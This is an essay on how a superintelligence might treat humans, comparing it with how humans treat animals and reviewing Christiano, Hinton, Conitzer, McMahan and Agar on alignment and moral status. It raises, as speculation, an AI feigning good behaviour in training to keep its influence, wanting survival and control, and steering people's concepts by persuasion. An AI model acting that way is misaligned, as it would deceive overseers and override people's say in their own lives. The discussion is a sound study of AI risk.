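A superintelligence that people had come to depend on might look after them, use them or ignore them. Human treatment of animals is a poor guide to which it would do, because humans do all three to animals. Many pet dogs sleep on the sofa and see a vet when they are ill. Farmers send pigs to slaughter at about six months old. Builders pour concrete over ants' nests without noticing them. Humans can also change how they treat a species when its intelligence has not changed. The United States government helped to wipe out wolves in Yellowstone National Park by the 1920s, then brought in wolves from Canada in 1995, over the objections of ranchers who expected to lose livestock.

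### Why pigs and dogs fare differently

If the gap in intelligence decided how humans treat an animal, animals of similar intelligence would get similar treatment. But pigs are not plainly less intelligent than dogs. Both recognize their own kind and humans, learn readily from rewards, and communicate by sound, smell and sight, according to *Comparing interspecific socio-communicative skills of socialized juvenile dogs and miniature pigs*. *Pigs as Pets* adds that domestic pigs can tell familiar people from strangers and are sensitive to whether a person is paying attention. Lea and Osthaus (*In what sense are dogs special?*, 2018) declined to rank species by intelligence, but they compared dogs with other carnivores, social hunters and domestic animals. They concluded that dogs' mental abilities are not exceptional for an animal in all three groups.

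Dogs and wolves are an even clearer case. Lea and Osthaus count them as one species because they interbreed freely and have fertile offspring, yet people have shot wolves while caring for dogs as pets.

Treatment also varies within a species. A growing number of people keep miniature pigs as companions. Lea and Osthaus cite an estimate of 400 million to 1.2 billion dogs worldwide, most of them village dogs rather than pampered pets. Village dogs live near people who tolerate them, and survive on handouts and scavenging.

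How people treat an animal depends much more on what they want from it than on its intelligence. Pigs grow quickly and taste good, and people have bred them mostly for growth and reproduction. Dogs guard houses, herd sheep and keep people company. Most people have little use for ants and notice them only when they get into the kitchen. Custom matters too, since some societies eat dogs and others refuse pork.

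Even when these wants are weak, they can decide an animal's fate. The philosopher McMahan (2009) writes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that people in the United States slaughter billions of animals a year for the difference in pleasure between meals with and without meat, which he considers trivial. Knowing that the animals can suffer has done little to change this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) remark in *Artificial Persons* that nobody really denies that pigs are sentient, but "it doesn't do them much good."

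### The missing premise about goals

These cases suggest that how a powerful party treats a weaker one depends on what the powerful party wants and how much the weaker one helps or hinders that goal. To predict how a superintelligence would treat humans, we therefore need a premise about its goals, and we cannot infer that premise from human motives.

People who compare humans with ants need only assume that a machine would want land, energy or raw materials and not care who was in the way, even if it hated no one. This worry is coherent, but it assumes both that the machine would be indifferent to people and that its projects would compete with theirs. Human indifference has left most ants unharmed because people and ants mostly want different things. A machine that covered the world's farmland with solar panels, however, would be competing with people for the land they need to grow food.

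Some optimists argue that a machine would not want to dominate anyone. As *The Selfish Machine* describes the argument, humans have drives for dominance and selfishness because they evolved by natural selection. AI did not, so there is no reason to suppose that it will develop the same drives. But the lack of that history removes a reason to expect kindness as well as a reason to expect cruelty. People feel affection for puppies partly because evolution made them respond to infants, and a machine that did not evolve this way may not feel affection for anything. A drive for dominance is also not necessary for harm, since builders can pour concrete over a nest without one.

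Training on human writing could still give a machine some human motives. But people write about dogs with affection and about pigs as food. Someone would have to find out which of these attitudes the machine had learned and whether it applied them to humans.

### Breeding dogs and training AI

Domestication turned wolves into animals that get on well with people, which may seem like more hopeful evidence. According to Lea and Osthaus, many researchers think that it involved a stage of scavenging around human settlements, so the wolves may have begun the process themselves. Humans later bred dogs for their own purposes, so the stronger party shaped the weaker one.

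People choose which behavior to reward in AI training, so they are in the breeder's position and the AI is in the dog's. These roles are reversed in the comparison between dogs and superintelligence, where humans are in the dog's position. If training produces a superintelligence, humans will have shaped an AI more powerful than they are.

In *Making Dogs Smarter Than Humans*, Treder (2009) suggested, tongue in cheek, that the first superintelligence should be a dog, because designing a friendly machine is hard and people have already spent thousands of years breeding dogs to be loyal and obedient. The same article describes an experiment in which two dogs learned to shake a paw, and the researcher then gave treats to only one of them. The other stopped performing and would not look the researcher in the eye. An ordinary dog that feels cheated can do little harm, but a superintelligent one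 could do a great deal. Even a contented dog doesn't want quite what its owner wants, and with unlimited power it might stop people from ever leaving for work.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano argues that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He is replying to Yudkowsky, who has compared training with natural selection, which favored people who had children but produced people who use contraception. Christiano thinks that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the whole range of present human behavior. If the most intelligent of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding program as it continued, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

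The success of a breeding program depends heavily on how capable the breeders are relative to what they breed. A dog breeder is more intelligent than the dogs and doesn't have to worry that a puppy is pretending to be friendly until it leaves the kennel. Christiano accepts that a capable enough AI might behave well in training, whatever its motives, to preserve its influence. In his example, the breeders become more capable along with the humans they breed. Developers could imitate this by using each generation of trusted AI to help train the next, but that works only if every generation deserves the trust.

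Being loved like a dog would not suit most people anyway. Owners who are fond of their dogs still neuter them, decide where they live and choose when to have them put down. Breeders, many of them fond of dogs, have given bulldogs such flat faces that many of the dogs struggle to breathe. A superintelligence could likewise be fond of humans and still leave them with very little say in their own lives.

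### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, argued at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would not work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he instead wants developers to give AI a "maternal instinct", so that it protects people as a mother protects her baby. He expects a superintelligence to have a strong desire to survive and gain control. Fortune reports that the only example he can cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby.

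A baby has no plan and cannot argue, but by crying it can get an exhausted adult out of bed. This example refutes the idea that the more intelligent party always gets its way. It also identifies a motive for the more intelligent party, which the comparison with dogs does not do for a superintelligence.

The mother's motive came from evolution, not from the baby. Over millions of years, parents who neglected their infants left fewer descendants, so the instinct to care for infants spread. Developers would have to produce something similar in a machine by other means, and Hinton said that he didn't know how, according to Entrepreneur. Evolved instincts also misfire. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's open mouth and rapid calls trigger the same response as a nest full of its own young. A machine with an imperfect instinct to care for people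 might likewise care for something that only resembled them.

A baby's dependence is also temporary. Most parents are raising someone who will become their equal, and they gradually give up control as the child learns to manage. If a superintelligence stayed far ahead of people, they would never outgrow its care. Adults also want a say in decisions that no baby makes. It is a stretch to say that a baby controls its mother. It can summon her, but it doesn't choose where the family lives, and she will take it to be vaccinated however loudly it screams.

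Hinton's model also relies on one kind of case, mothers and babies, and some mothers neglect their babies despite the maternal instinct. Cats are perhaps a second, weaker example, because they can wake their owners for breakfast but the owners still decide whether the cats may go outside.

### Ants that give the orders

Suppose someone solved Hinton's problem and built a superintelligence that sincerely tried to do what people wanted. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer doubts that people would know what to ask for. He expects such a machine to have options that no human could have imagined. No human can give an example of one, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes those humans' memoirs. The humans do what the ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for ants.

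In the opening memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near, with little thought for their own safety. When a disease starts killing large numbers of ants, the humans don't know what to do. They have only worked on tasks that ants understand, so they have never developed medicine.

Giving the humans more freedom leads to the anteater farm. These humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters close to an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, drop each one beside the ants, and then spear it. Sometimes the anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but the process maximizes their satisfaction on average. If the ants could understand this, they would think it worse than having no humans at all. But they could not have predicted the farms, and nobody can explain them to the ants.

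The ants might try to prevent this by allowing humans to take only actions that ants can recognize. In the memoir where they do, humans identify a deadly fungus and steer infected ants away from the others. But the humans aren't allowed to develop a drug against the fungus, because that is too far beyond what ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

The final memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. The council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behavior. After much controversy, it has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would slow down for them and they could watch other colonies develop. The narrator is a lowly engineer who works on the spaceships.

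Conitzer isn't sure the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. The council could instead maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for them. A superintelligence that guessed what people would want if they were far more intelligent would face the same difficulty.

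Conitzer admits that the comparison fails in places. Ants could never control humans, and ants and humans both evolved, while people will make AI. He replies that he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it. That is a fair answer to both objections, because the anteater farm would be just as bad for the ants however the humans came to serve them. He also assumes that people will not enhance their own minds with implants or biological changes.

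The memoirs imply that many current approaches to aligning AI would fall short for an AI that was to people as people are to ants. Conitzer suspects that the researchers working on them often have a weaker kind of AI in mind, perhaps without realizing it, and he suggests several:

- An AI only a little ahead of people, so that a talented person could nearly match its grasp of any single subject after a lifetime of study.
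- An AI with a few vastly superior abilities, which might design an organism that kills everyone even though it understood much of the world less well than people do.
- An AI that imitates people with little real understanding, and is dangerous because of its speed and scale.
- An AI that is not superintelligent but can build one that is.
- An AI that surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human, as someone raised in a black-and-white room could learn all about color without knowing what it is like to see red.

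He doubts that AI would stop only a little ahead of people, and thinks an AI that surpasses people in only a few abilities is more realistic. This kind of AI is also the closest to today's systems, which win mathematics contests but do poorly at open-ended research. People can question such a system, test its work and correct it, so comparing them to ants would make their position look more hopeless than it is.

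### Concepts that people can revise

Even with a true superintelligence, people would have an advantage over Conitzer's ants, because they can say what they want and change their minds. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and some residents began breeding rats. The officials had not foreseen rat farms, just as the ants had not foreseen anteater farms. But the officials understood the problem as soon as they found out, and they stopped paying.

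People also revise their concepts when a new option creates cases that the old concepts fit poorly. Doctors used to pronounce people dead when their heart and breathing stopped. Then ventilators began to keep patients breathing after their brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a brain-based definition of death, and many countries later adopted one. Few people had thought about such patients before ventilators existed, but people could discuss the question once it arose.

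Unlike the council, a superintelligence could therefore ask people whether they want an option. Most people can understand an offer to travel near the speed of light well enough to accept or refuse it. Conitzer's argument fails for every option that the machine can explain, including those that nobody foresaw, but it holds for options that people could never understand, if there are any. Conitzer thinks there may be, and points to how little intuitive understanding of quantum physics people have gained in a century.

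Revising a concept also takes time. The new definition of death took years to spread, and some people still reject it. A superintelligence might raise an equally hard question every hour, and people would have to either make it wait or let it settle many of the questions alone.

The machine would also be the one explaining the options, and if it were at least as persuasive as current AI, it might lead people to revise their concepts in whatever way suited it.

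Conitzer thinks much depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he adds that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. In that case, a machine could treat people badly without making a moral mistake, because people would matter less than they had supposed.

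### Whether a superintelligence would matter more than people

Most people would save a baby from a burning house before a dog. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) imagines an AI that can feel a trillion times as much pleasure as any human, and asks whether people should accept that someone ought to save the AI before them in an emergency. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes a related fear that AI with higher moral status than humans could have a legitimate claim to scarce resources, even at humanity's expense.

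These arguments usually assume that humans matter more than dogs because humans have greater mental abilities. McMahan shows that common beliefs don't fit this assumption well. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Almost nobody would accept killing a person with a severe cognitive disability to save several others, even if that person's mental abilities were below the chimpanzee's. If most people are right about both cases, humans' moral status depends on something other than mental ability, so greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily give a machine higher status. McMahan thinks nobody has justified treating the two cases so differently.

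McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", genetically enhanced beings whose mental abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Chalmers's definition of AI++ has nearly the same form. Suppose that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

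The philosopher Allen Buchanan disagrees. He thinks a person has full moral status because they can act for reasons and hold others to account, and that everyone who can do this well enough has the same status, even if some do it better. People vary widely in how well they reason, yet hardly anyone concludes that the best reasoners have a stronger right to life. If Buchanan is right, a superintelligence could not have a higher moral status than people. The comparison with dogs would then fail for moral status, however large the gap in intelligence, because humans are above the threshold for full status and dogs are below it.

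McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the same abilities wouldn't raise a being's status. But self-consciousness seems to have emerged as evolution improved abilities that animals already had, and further improvement might produce something that humans lack. For example, a supra-person might directly experience what someone else feels while reflecting on it from its own point of view, which could be better for moral judgment than empathy. McMahan finds the idea of a single threshold, with all humans (after birth) above it and all animals below it, "too congenial to be true", but he concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

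Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there is probably a moral status higher than that of persons. He compares moral status to the classes at a language school. Students in the intermediate class vary in how much Spanish they know, but someone who knows far more belongs in the advanced class. The differences in reasoning among humans might likewise be too small to affect their status, while a much larger difference would. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, so Agar infers that there is probably a fourth level above human reasoning. He says that people cannot describe this level because anyone who really understood the reasoning it requires would already have reached it.

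Three levels of moral status are very few to extrapolate from. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can reason about what to do. Neither difference is a reason to expect another. Agar accepts that people would be just as unable to describe a fourth level if there were none. He also recommends deferring to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as students defer to a mathematician. But a superintelligence judging its own importance would have an interest in the answer, just as people have an interest in believing that nothing could matter more than they do.

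Agar concludes that people should not create beings who might have a higher status. Humans perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and the new beings might be equally entitled to experiment on humans. Nobody has a duty to create these beings, so people can avoid the conflict by not creating them. He thinks even a moderate probability of such harm makes it wrong to take the risk.

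Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend a threshold for equal status that AI could reach without being superintelligent. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life counts as a full and equal member of society. They argue that an AI could in principle have both capacities without feeling anything, although no current system has them. Rawls's wording leaves no obvious room for a rank above equal member. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think artificial persons should be treated exactly like humans, partly because artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same person over time and in what they need to keep existing.

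These differences would matter a great deal in an emergency, because developers can copy an AI. Suppose again that killing one innocent person is permissible only to save about a thousand others. If each copy of a superintelligence is a separate person with the same status as a human, saving five thousand copies from deletion could justify killing a human, even though no copy matters more than the human. Saving the copies could not justify the killing if they are all one person, or if a copy that someone can restore from a backup has not died.
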